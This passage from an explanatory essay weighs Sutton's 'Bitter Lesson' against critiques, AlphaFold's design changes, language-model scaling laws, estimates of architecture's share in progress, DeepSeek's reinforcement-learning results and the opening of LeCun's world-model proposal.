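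Brooks also complained that Sutton ignored how much money and power computation requires. Training was becoming too expensive for university departments, and a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain runs on 20. Training has continued to get more expensive, which affects who can do the research but is weaker evidence about which methods work best. Sutton now shares the goal of efficiency, since the company he co-founded hopes eventually to run a trillion-parameter system on 20 watts.

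### Welling on scarce data

Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, replied in April 2019 that compute is little use without data. A flexible learner can find the structure of a problem by itself if it has plenty of data, but when data are scarce, someone has to supply part of that structure, and a model built on knowledge of the problem will do better. The straight line that beat the polynomial on ten points is a small example.

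This kind of scarcity is common outside games and the internet. The blog post *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson* (2026) gives the example of medical imaging, where good scans with expert annotations are hard to get. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, in which physicists calculate the behaviour of particles on a grid. Cranmer says ordinary deep learning is close to hopeless there, but works when designers enforce the theory's symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the lesson applies best where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

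Sutton's supporters can answer that scarcity is often temporary, since laboratories pool their records and a network trained on a related subject may need only a few examples of the new one. This answer works well for medical scans, which hospitals produce all the time, but poorly for rare diseases. Welling's objection is consistent with Sutton's four cases, because researchers could collect or generate a great deal of data in each, but it limits how far anyone can generalise from them.

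### Chosen cases and uncounted failures

Critics also object that Sutton chose his cases knowing how they had turned out. Nielsen mentions operating systems and pocket calculators, which people program by hand. He adds that better algorithms, which came from human understanding, have contributed far more to factoring large numbers than faster machines have. Nielsen thinks that excluding these examples as not AI problems defines AI as whatever hand-written programs do badly, which would make the lesson true by definition. Language models now write a good deal of software, but the result is still an ordinary program, so learned systems may end up writing such tools without replacing them.

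Sutton also leaves out general methods that failed. GPS relied on general-purpose search, and for decades programs with specialised knowledge were more useful. Neural networks lost most contests in object recognition until 2012. Sutton could say that his claim covers only methods that keep improving with compute, but it would then have been little help to a researcher choosing a method in 1970, who had no way to know which ones those were. Scaling laws have since made the claim easier to test in advance. Researchers can train small versions of two designs at several compute budgets and compare how fast the errors fall, though the trends may not hold at untested sizes.

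Sutton's lesson also assumes that compute will keep getting cheaper. Brooks reported in 2019 that some computer architects saw the doubling time for a single chip stretching from one year towards twenty. Nielsen expected a slower decline, with perhaps another millionfold improvement for the same money over a few decades. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that the amount of computation a dollar buys on graphics processors had been doubling about every two and a half years, which is growth of about a third each year. It later found that the compute used to train the leading models had grown four- or fivefold each year since 2010. Most of that growth must therefore have come from larger budgets, longer training runs and more specialised chips. Falling prices, which Sutton called the ultimate reason for his lesson, explain only a small part of the scaling that people now cite in its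 favour. Budgets cannot grow that fast for long.

### AlphaFold as an outside test

Protein structure prediction is a useful check on the essay because Sutton did not choose it, and the important results came after he wrote. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists can easily read the sequence, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In a blind competition in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shape of the protein's backbone with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

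*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with biological and geometric knowledge built into its design. The network takes in the protein's sequence and an alignment of related sequences from other organisms. The alignment is useful because amino acids at positions that tend to mutate together are probably in contact. The network also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. It updates the entries in triangles, which reflects the geometric fact that if A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 11 apart. A final module treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation, and its calculations give the same result however the whole protein is turned.

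AlphaFold 3 removed a good part of this, as Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, explain:

| Built-in structure | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of related sequences | A main input to all 48 blocks of the network | Four small blocks at the start |
| Table of pairs, with triangle updates | 48 blocks | 48 blocks, largely unchanged |
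| Description of the shape | A rigid piece for each amino acid, plus angles for its side chain | Plain coordinates for each atom |
| Effect of turning the molecule | Handled by the design of the final module | Learned from randomly turned examples |
| Rules of chemical bonding | Carefully tuned penalties in training | No such penalties |

The new final module is a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from the positions of atoms. To make a prediction, it starts with pure noise and removes it step by step. Removing a little noise teaches it local chemistry, and removing a lot teaches it the overall shape.

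AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they combine with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. On 428 complexes of a protein and a small molecule, it did much better than traditional docking programs, even though those programs received information from the solved structure. It outperformed specialised systems in all but one of the categories tested. On ten RNA structures, it did not match the best entry that had help from human experts.

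Part of this fits Sutton's pattern. Rigid pieces and side-chain angles suited amino acids but were awkward for other molecules, so built-in knowledge that had worked well on the original problem limited the system's range. Some of this knowledge had also mattered less than people thought. According to the review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* (2024), the new module dropped almost everything that biologists had credited for AlphaFold 2's success. Abramson and colleagues had already noticed that simplifying the old module reduced accuracy only slightly.

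The rest of the AlphaFold 3 case fits Sutton's lesson less well. AlphaFold 3 kept the table of pairs and its triangles, and it still depends on evolutionary evidence, since it is less accurate on proteins with few known relatives. Its diffusion module also introduced a new fault by producing neat structures for parts of a protein that have none. The researchers largely fixed this by adding predictions from an extended version of AlphaFold 2 to the training data, so the simpler system learned partly from the more structured one. The same organisation revised its own design, so the change was not a win for an opposing approach. The two versions differ in too many ways to show how much the removals themselves improved accuracy. They do show that designers can take out built-in parts one at a time, once a system works and they can measure what each part contributes.

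### Whether language models follow the lesson

The essay's title has become a slogan. Sonya Huang, an investor who interviewed Sutton for Sequoia Capital, told him it may be the phrase she hears most in meetings, where people ask whether a plan is "bitter lesson pilled". ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes a soft version of the slogan, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation, from a hard version, that scale is all anyone needs. Sutton's text supports only the soft version.

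Many readers regard language models as the best confirmation the essay has had. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, writes that GPT-type models have proved it truer than Sutton would have dared imagine, though he asks where its limits are. An essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge attributes the abilities of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-6 mainly to scale. Training methods also changed a great deal between those models, so that explanation is too simple, but the basic case is strong. Linguists had spent decades writing grammars and dictionaries for computers, and a network with no built-in grammar, trained only to predict the next word, overtook all of that work once it was large enough.

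Sutton is less sure that language models support his lesson. He told Patel that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because their text comes from people. He expects them to run short of that text and then lose to systems that learn from their own experience, which would make them another case of the error he described. By August 2026 he was calling them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson.

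The original essay gives this second judgment little support. It praises speech recognition for "learning on huge training sets", but people had transcribed those recordings, and people had also labelled the photographs that trained the vision systems. If learning from human data counted as a success for general methods in 2019, it should count for language models too. The blog post on the "loophole" accepts that Sutton was writing about knowledge that researchers put in by hand, but argues that the omission matters. Go programs can generate data for any part of the game where they need more training, whereas developers of language models can train only on text that people have already written. The post compares choosing training text for its effect on particular benchmarks to the old practice of writing rules for particular cases.

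Laboratories are trying to relieve the shortage with synthetic data, which is generated by programs. Sutton calls this "a big mistake", because any such program describes a far smaller world than the real one. Khurram Javed, his former student and business partner, adds that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data are good. Huang objected that companies train self-driving cars largely in simulation, and Javed replied that engineers have to keep repairing the simulators. Sutton and Javed's argument is weaker in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer without human help. Sutton concedes that mathematics is different, because the consequences of a step can be calculated and don't have to be discovered in the world.

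Patel proposed a compromise in which a language model is the starting point and then learns from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing in principle rules this out, but he rejected it because, he said, people who started with human knowledge had become locked into it in every earlier case. He admitted that he was speculating about why. DeepMind is a counterexample, because it moved from AlphaGo to the self-taught AlphaGo Zero in about a year and a half. So far, language models confirm what Sutton wrote about hand-built knowledge. His separate prediction that human text will hold them back will remain untested until a system that learned without such text can compete with them across a comparable range of tasks.

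Patel also raised the possibility that machines could become capable AI researchers, which would undermine the essay's main premise. Sutton assumes that compute grows while the supply of researchers does not, so hand-crafted solutions lose. If machines did become capable researchers, the supply of skilled design work would grow along with compute, and elaborate special-purpose designs might succeed again. Sutton doubted this because AlphaZero had improved on its predecessors by dropping outside expertise. But he also wrote in the essay that the search for good approximations should be "by our methods, not by us". A cognitive architecture that machines discovered would fit this advice, and the architecture side could still be right that a general intelligence needs one.

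## How much of the progress of language models came from architecture, 2017 to 2026

Language models have changed in architecture as well as in scale, which many people credit for their progress. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which within a few years replaced an older design, the LSTM, in almost all language models. Several groups have since tried to measure how much of the improvement came from that change and how much from compute, data and training methods. They compared network architectures, not cognitive ones, so their results mainly concern efficiency.

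### How an LSTM and a transformer read a sentence

Both networks learn to predict the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. If the text so far is "The keys to the old cabinet", the next word is more likely to be "are" than "is" because "keys", four words before "cabinet", is plural.

An LSTM (short for "long short-term memory") is a recurrent network that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. It reads one token at a time and carries a list of numbers of fixed length, the cell state $c$, from each token to the next. In its usual form it updates the state by

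$$c_t = f_t\odot c_{t-1} + i_t\odot g_t$$

where $g_t$ is new content and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The *forget gate* $f_t$ and the *input gate* $i_t$ are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The network computes all three from the current token and its own previous output. Suppose one entry of the state is 1 after "keys", to record a plural subject, and the forget gate multiplies it by 0.95 at every later word. It is still about 0.81 after four words but only 0.006 after a hundred. Training can push the gate closer to 1, but everything the network will need from the text still has to fit into the same list.

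A transformer keeps a separate record of every token. Each layer computes three vectors for a token, called its query $q$, key $k$ and value $v$. It then compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and averages their values according to how well they match:

$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{j\le t} w_j v_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{\,q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{m\le t}e^{\,q_t\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

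Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query or key vector. This operation is called *attention*. Suppose that at "cabinet" the scaled match $q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$ is 3 for "keys", 1 for "cabinet" itself and 0 for the other four words. Then "keys" gets 75 per cent of the weight, "cabinet" 10 per cent, and each of the others just under 4 per cent. The formula doesn't weaken the match with distance, although more words in between would take some of the weight. Each layer has several of these attention units, or heads, followed by a *feedforward* part that processes each token separately and usually holds about two-thirds of the layer's parameters.

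Attention suits graphics processors, which are fastest when they can do many multiplications at once. During training, an LSTM must process a 1,000-token passage in 1,000 successive steps, because each step needs the result of the one before. A transformer processes all the tokens together in a few large matrix multiplications, and only its layers, typically a few dozen, have to run in order. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length, from about 500,000 per head for 1,000 tokens to 50 million for 10,000. A trained transformer also loses much of its speed advantage when generating text, because it produces one token at a time, as an LSTM does.

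### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, on up to 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's *loss*, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 5 per cent would have a loss of 3.0. The results fitted three simple formulas over several orders of magnitude:

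$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}\quad L(D)=\left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}\quad L(C)=\left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $C$ the compute, in units of about $8.6\times10^{19}$ FLOP. Each formula applies when nothing else limits the model. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 per cent, and increasing the compute tenfold lowers it by about 11 per cent.

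The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. This is good evidence for the learning side, but loss falls so slowly as compute grows that the compute formula implies a laboratory would need about 80 per cent more compute to make up a 3 per cent difference. The finding also covers only the proportions of transformers, not other architectures.

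Changing the design itself made a clearer difference. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did but later tokens less well, as one would expect if their fixed-size memory limits them.

The 2020 paper's advice on how to divide compute between model size and data turned out to be wrong. It recommended putting most of any increase into size, so that ten times more compute would train a model about five times larger on only twice as much data. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that year, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 transformers at DeepMind and found that size and data should grow at the same rate.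 They tested this by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher.

Their fitted formula shows why the balance matters:

$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Putting the two models into the formula gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
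| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla also did better than Gopher in practice, scoring 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects, more than 7 percentage points higher. Both models were transformers, so the gain came from a better division of the computing budget between model size and data. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), later researchers have confirmed that size and data should grow at about the same rate, although the best ratio between them depends on the quality of the text.

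Developers no longer follow either paper's recipe. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, so companies now train smaller models on many more tokens. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates that the most extreme frontier models use about a hundred times the Chinchilla amount. Laboratories still use scaling laws to predict the results of large training runs from small ones.

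### Ten architectures compared

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), a Google study, compared ten network architectures by training over 100 models with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. All the models trained on the same web text for the same number of steps, then trained further on language-understanding tasks. The slopes below show how quickly each architecture's loss fell as compute increased, so higher is better. The table separately lists two versions of the plain transformer with general improvements.

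| Design | Main difference from the plain transformer | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | | 0.54 |
| Universal Transformer | Reuses the same weights in successive layers | 0.50 |
| GLU-Transformer | Adds gates to the feedforward part | 0.49 |
| Funnel Transformer | Shortens the sequence as it passes through the layers | 0.47 |
| Evolved Transformer | Comes from an automatic search over designs | 0.44 |
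| MoS-Transformer | Has a more flexible output layer | 0.43 |
| Lightweight convolution | Replaces attention with convolution | 0.32 |
| MLP-Mixer | Mixes positions in the input with fixed weights | 0.32 |
| Performer | Uses a cheaper approximation of attention | 0.25 |
| Switch Transformer | Uses a different part of the network for each token | 0.23 |
| ALBERT | Shares one set of weights among all layers | 0.08 |

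The plain transformer scaled best. Its loss fell by 8.4 per cent from the "base" size to the "large" one, compared with only 2.7 per cent for Performer. But it was not the best at every size. On one set of language tasks, the Evolved Transformer beat it at the small size, 66.2 to 65.3, but lost at the largest, 78.3 to 81.5. A laboratory that tested only small models could easily have picked the wrong architecture for large ones.

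The slopes were also a poor guide to which designs laboratories would later adopt. The MoS-Transformer had a lower loss than the plain transformer at every size tested, although its largest version used about 75 per cent more compute. Gated feedforward parts, as in the GLU-Transformer, are now standard. The Switch Transformer's slope was low partly because of its largest model, which Tay and colleagues say they had scaled badly. Most of the biggest models today use a version of the Switch Transformer's central idea. Every model also trained for the same number of steps regardless of size, which differs from the balanced training that Chinchilla made popular.

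The MLP-Mixer provides the best evidence here that architectures with the same loss can differ in important ways. Its largest version reached a loss of 1.61, the same as the "large" plain transformer, but scored 57.3 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, while the transformer scored 86.4. Many of these tasks require comparing two sentences, and the Mixer's input network had no attention to do this. On photographs, a Mixer had come close to the first Vision Transformers, so a lack of attention could matter much less for images than for language.

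### Reconstructing a 22,000-fold gain

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used over 200 published results to estimate how much better methods contributed over time, which comparisons at one moment cannot show. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved every eight or nine months since 2012, a reduction of roughly 22,000 times by 2023. It estimated that the transformer's contribution was equivalent to having 3 to 46 times as much compute. The range is wide because published models differ in many ways at once.

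In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments to try to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. The figures given here are from their later revision. They first replaced components one at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. A better way of normalising the numbers inside the network improved efficiency by a factor of 1.9, a newer optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights) by 1.7, a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.4, and a gated feedforward part by 1.2. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed efficiency by less than 5 per cent.

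These improvements also overlapped. If the separate gains from four changes had multiplied, a modern transformer would be about 3.6 times as efficient as one close to the 2017 original. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two and found that the modern one was only 1.3 times as efficient. Most of the small architectural refinements since 2017 therefore did little for efficiency at this scale, though some make large training runs more stable.

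In a comparison of LSTMs with modern transformers at a range of sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The transformer's advantage nearly quadrupled between those two losses, though neither design changed.

A short calculation explains why. Subtract the part of the loss that no model can remove, and suppose that what remains falls with compute as $A\,C^{-a}$ for the old network and $B\,C^{-b}$ for the new one, with $b$ greater than $a$. Let $C'$ be the compute the new network needs to match the old one:

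$$A\,C^{-a}=B\,(C')^{-b}\quad\Rightarrow\quad C'=\left(\frac BA\right)^{1/b}C^{\,a/b}$$

The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two budgets:

$$\frac{C}{C'}=\left(\frac AB\right)^{1/b}C^{\,1-a/b}$$

If the exponents are equal, $C$ cancels out and the gain is the same at every scale, but if the new network's exponent is larger, the gain grows with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues measured $a=0.067$ for the LSTM and $b=0.093$ for the modern transformer, so the gain grows as $C^{0.28}$. They put the irreducible loss at 1.9, so lowering the total loss from 5.3 to 4.4 lowers the reducible part from 3.4 to 2.5. The LSTM needs $(3.4/2.5)^{1/0.067}$, or about 98 times as much compute, to do this, and the transformer needs $(3.4/2.5)^{1/0.093}$, or about 27 times as much. The gain therefore increases by a factor of 98/27, or 3.6, from 7.9 to about 29. Every further tenfold increase in the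 LSTM's compute budget nearly doubles the gain.

Extending the curves to the budgets of 2023 gives the following breakdown. Because gains multiply, the last column compares their logarithms.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6 times | 12% |
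| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Two changes account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain, and only one of them changed the architecture. The total reconstructed gain is also smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The difference could come from better data, many small improvements or errors in either estimate.

These are extrapolations from very small models. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. The 2023 budget was tens of thousands of times larger than that of any of these runs, so a modest error in the slopes matters a great deal. When the researchers changed the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also found little published advice on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers had spent years learning to scale transformers, so better-tuned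 LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the passages were only 128 tokens long, and longer ones might well have increased the transformer's lead, since Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fell behind late in a passage.

Ho and colleagues found that training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over the period. In the reconstruction, better methods added about 3.5 more, of which the transformer supplied about 2.5. If the reconstruction is roughly right, the transformer accounts for a little under a quarter of the total progress, or between about a sixth and a third if the exponents are off by as much as in the researchers' test. This division is somewhat artificial, because the transformer's gain would have been far smaller without the growth in compute.

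A gain that increases with scale can also make progress look steadier than it is. Suppose a laboratory trains the same kind of modern transformer every year on a growing budget. Its methods would seem to become about 63 per cent more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but would show no improvement against an ordinary transformer. The apparently steady halving of the compute needed to reach a given performance may therefore owe much to the invention of the transformer in 2017 and the money later spent on using it.

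The growing gap is strong evidence for the architecture side on efficiency. But the LSTM also kept improving, so the experiment does not show that the transformer was necessary. The transformer also does not resemble the designs that architecture-first researchers usually propose. Its main advantage over the LSTM is that it can use earlier text more flexibly, and it learns how to use that text during training.

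### Better text and better networks

In 2026 Patel and Han varied the training data, which Gundlach and colleagues had not done. They combined a typical public training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with typical public text collections. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model, and included optimisers and other settings as well as changes to the network. The text ranged from pages that Reddit users had linked to, about 9 billion tokens, to a much larger selection that a trained classifier had filtered from the web.

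At a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12, compared with 3.7 for better recipes. The two gains were mostly independent, so a new recipe usually helped even without new text. All the recipes used transformers, so the comparison leaves out the largest architectural change. It also relies on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and well-filtered English prose may help more with these than with programming or long tasks.

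Careful selection of text may matter less for larger models. Small models have little capacity to spare for bad text, while large ones can tolerate more of it and may run out of text if developers filter too strictly. Patel and Han also think their measure undervalues work on model design, whose main benefit may have been making much larger training runs possible. A method that prevents a large run from failing can matter a great deal even if it saves no compute in a small one.

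Other analysts have reached similar conclusions about data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that most of the apparent progress in algorithms may have come from better data, and much of the rest from a few changes whose benefits grow with scale. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) also makes the case for data, but notes that laboratories had recently begun to make bigger changes to their networks than they did between 2022 and 2024.

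### Mixtures of experts and cheaper attention

The most widely used of these changes is the *mixture of experts*. It replaces the feedforward part of a layer with many versions, called experts, and a small trained router chooses a few of them for each token. The network can then store much more without doing more calculation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token.

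Estimates of the benefit of mixture-of-experts differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant twofold gain, based on earlier studies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, cites larger estimates from two papers on scaling laws. *Towards Greater Leverage* gives a gain of 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* gives 20 at only $10^{20}$. In both papers, the gain grows with compute. If so, Gundlach and colleagues have underestimated what architecture contributed after 2017. Training mixture-of-experts and dense networks at several large compute budgets could settle this, but it would be expensive.

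Designers have also tried to avoid the growing cost of attention over long texts. *Linear attention* replaces the exponential in the attention formula with a product $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a simple function applied to each vector. The network then no longer needs to keep every earlier key and value. It can add each new pair to a running total,

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\phi(k_t)\,v_t^{\top}$$

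and apply each new query to that. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, the total $S$ has 16,384 numbers however long the text is. Ordinary attention would have to store 25.6 million numbers per head after 100,000 tokens.

The equation for $S$ closely resembles the LSTM's update of its cell state, and newer versions include a forget gate. Unlike an LSTM, a linear-attention layer can process a whole passage in parallel during training. But it shares the LSTM's basic limitation, because everything it stores must fit into a fixed amount of space. This probably helps explain why Performer, an early network of this type, scaled so poorly in the 2022 comparison.

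*Hybrid* networks therefore combine linear layers with full-attention layers. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, from October 2025, has three linear layers for every full one. The company reported that it outperformed full attention with the same training, while cutting the memory needed for long texts by up to 75 per cent. Alibaba used a similar mixture in its much larger Qwen3.5 in February 2026. MiniMax, another Chinese company, used a hybrid in January 2025 but returned to full attention that October, explaining that hybrid attention had shown weaknesses in complex reasoning at larger scale.

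These reports come from the companies that built the models, and outsiders have not repeated the largest comparisons. The reports suggest that linear attention can replace much of full attention, but perhaps not all of it. They also show that the transformer is still changing, mostly in ways that reduce the computation needed for long texts and large networks, although some researchers want to replace it.

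### The same network with different training

The opposite experiment keeps the network and changes how it learns. One of the clearest examples is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. DeepSeek took the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which had learned mainly by predicting text, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DeepSeek gave this model no worked solutions to imitate. Simple rules rewarded it for a correct final answer, which a program could check, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

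The learning algorithm, called GRPO, works roughly as follows:

1. Give the model a problem and let it write several complete answers.
2. Score each answer with the rules.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each answer's score, and divide by the group's standard deviation.
4. Adjust the weights to make the tokens in the better answers more probable and those in the worse ones less probable, with limits on how far the model can move at once.

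Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Subtracting the average score, 0.25, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives each correct answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only if the model can already solve some problems by chance.

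DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that its score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during reinforcement learning. The network had the same layers, experts and number of weights throughout, so reinforcement learning alone more than quadrupled the score. Taking the most common answer from many attempts at each problem raised it further, to 86.7 per cent.

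Part of the gain came from longer answers. During training the model began to write out much more reasoning, including checks of its own work, and each extra token adds another pass through the network. Reinforcement learning partly got around the transformer's limited calculation per token by teaching the model to use more tokens on harder problems. Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the general move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as ten times more pretraining compute would, but with much more computation per answer.

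The improvement also varied by subject. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, went through several rounds of both imitation and reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that it scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, against 39.2 for the standard V3, and 65.9 against 36.2 on a programming test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its lead was smaller, at 71.5 to 59.1. Programs can easily check answers in mathematics and code, so the learning algorithm got more feedback in those subjects.

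Reinforcement learning also seems to need a capable model to start from. Forethought notes that small models trained this way stop improving much earlier than large ones, though it found no clean measurement of how the benefit changes with scale. DeepSeek got better results from smaller models by training them to imitate R1's written reasoning than by applying the same reinforcement learning to them. Two of the models trained by imitation, one based on Alibaba's Qwen and the other on Meta's Llama, beat OpenAI's o1-mini at mathematics and programming. Neither used a mixture of experts, so what R1 had learned did not depend on that part of its design. But both were transformers, so the experiment does not show whether a large LSTM could have learned the same skills.

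## Researchers who say language models lack a necessary part, 2022 to 2026

Larger size, better training text and reinforcement learning have improved language models, but they are still transformers that learn mainly by predicting human text. Several well-known researchers believe such improvements will never produce general intelligence because the basic design lacks something necessary. Yann LeCun says it needs a world model learned from video, Gary Marcus says it needs symbols, and François Chollet says it needs a search over programs. Richard Sutton, who is on the learning side of the debate, says it needs the ability to keep learning indefinitely.

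### LeCun's plan for a whole agent

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes what he himself calls a cognitive architecture. He asks how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when self-driving systems need huge numbers of examples and trials. His answer is that the teenager already has a world model, and can predict that taking a bend too fast will end badly without having to try it. The proposed agent has six modules:

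- *Perception* estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- The *world model* predicts how that state will change, including in response to actions the agent is only considering.
- The *cost* module gives each state a number, which is low for good states. Designers fix one part of it, the intrinsic cost, to cover things like pain, hunger and curiosity. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.
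- *Short-term memory* stores past and predicted states with their costs.
- The *actor* proposes actions.
- The *configurator* adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

In "Mode-1" the actor chooses an action directly from the current state, as in a reflex. In "Mode-2" the agent plans:

1. Perception estimates the current state $s_0$.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions $a_0, a_1, \ldots, a_{T-1}$.
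3. The world model predicts the resulting states one after another, $s_{t+1}=\mathrm{Pred}(s_t,a_t)$.
4. The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states, $F=\sum_t C(s_t)$.
5. The actor changes the actions to lower $F$, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until the plan is good enough.
6. The agent carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

LeCun makes every module differentiable, so backpropagation can calculate how a small change in each action would affect the total cost. Engineers have long controlled machines by a similar method, but they wrote the models and costs themselves, whereas LeCun's agent would learn its world model and part of its cost. The agent has only one world model, so it can think through only one difficult task at a time. Once it has found good plans, it can train the Mode-1 policy to imitate them, and the skill becomes automatic. Soar's chunking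 did something similar with rules, and AlphaGo Zero did so by training its network to imitate its search.

The configurator is supposed to break a complex task into subgoals, but LeCun calls it the "most mysterious" part of the design and does not say how it would work. He also describes the short-term memory as somewhat fuzzy. His proposal therefore gives the most detail about prediction and the least about control, the part Soar's designers had worked out most fully.

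### Predicting a description instead of pixels

A world model trained to predict every pixel of a video has to predict many details that don't matter. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who needs to anticipate other cars but not the position of each leaf. LeCun's solution is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. One encoder turns the video so far into a list of numbers, another does the same for what comes next, and a predictor learns to calculate the second list from the first. The encoders can leave out details that are hard to predict.

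An encoder could leave out everything by producing the same list of numbers for every video. The predictor would then always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. LeCun prevents this *collapse* by also requiring that each number vary from one video to another and that the numbers be as independent of each other as possible. When several futures are plausible, such as a car turning left or right, the predictor can take an extra variable whose value selects one of them.

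LeCun also wants to stack JEPAs so that the higher ones predict further ahead in less detail. A high-level model might predict that a cook making crêpes will mix batter and then fry it, while a low-level one predicts how the cook's hand will move over the next fraction of a second. He did not know in 2022 whether such a hierarchy could be trained from video.

### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested the central part of the idea at Meta. They trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. Training hid parts of each clip and minimised

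$$\lVert P(\Delta, E(x))-\bar E(y)\rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the clip with parts hidden, $y$ is the full clip, $E$ is the encoder and $P$ is the predictor. $\Delta$ identifies the hidden parts for the predictor, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. $\bar E$ is a copy of the encoder that isn't trained directly but is slowly updated to match $E$. Using this copy is another way to prevent collapse.

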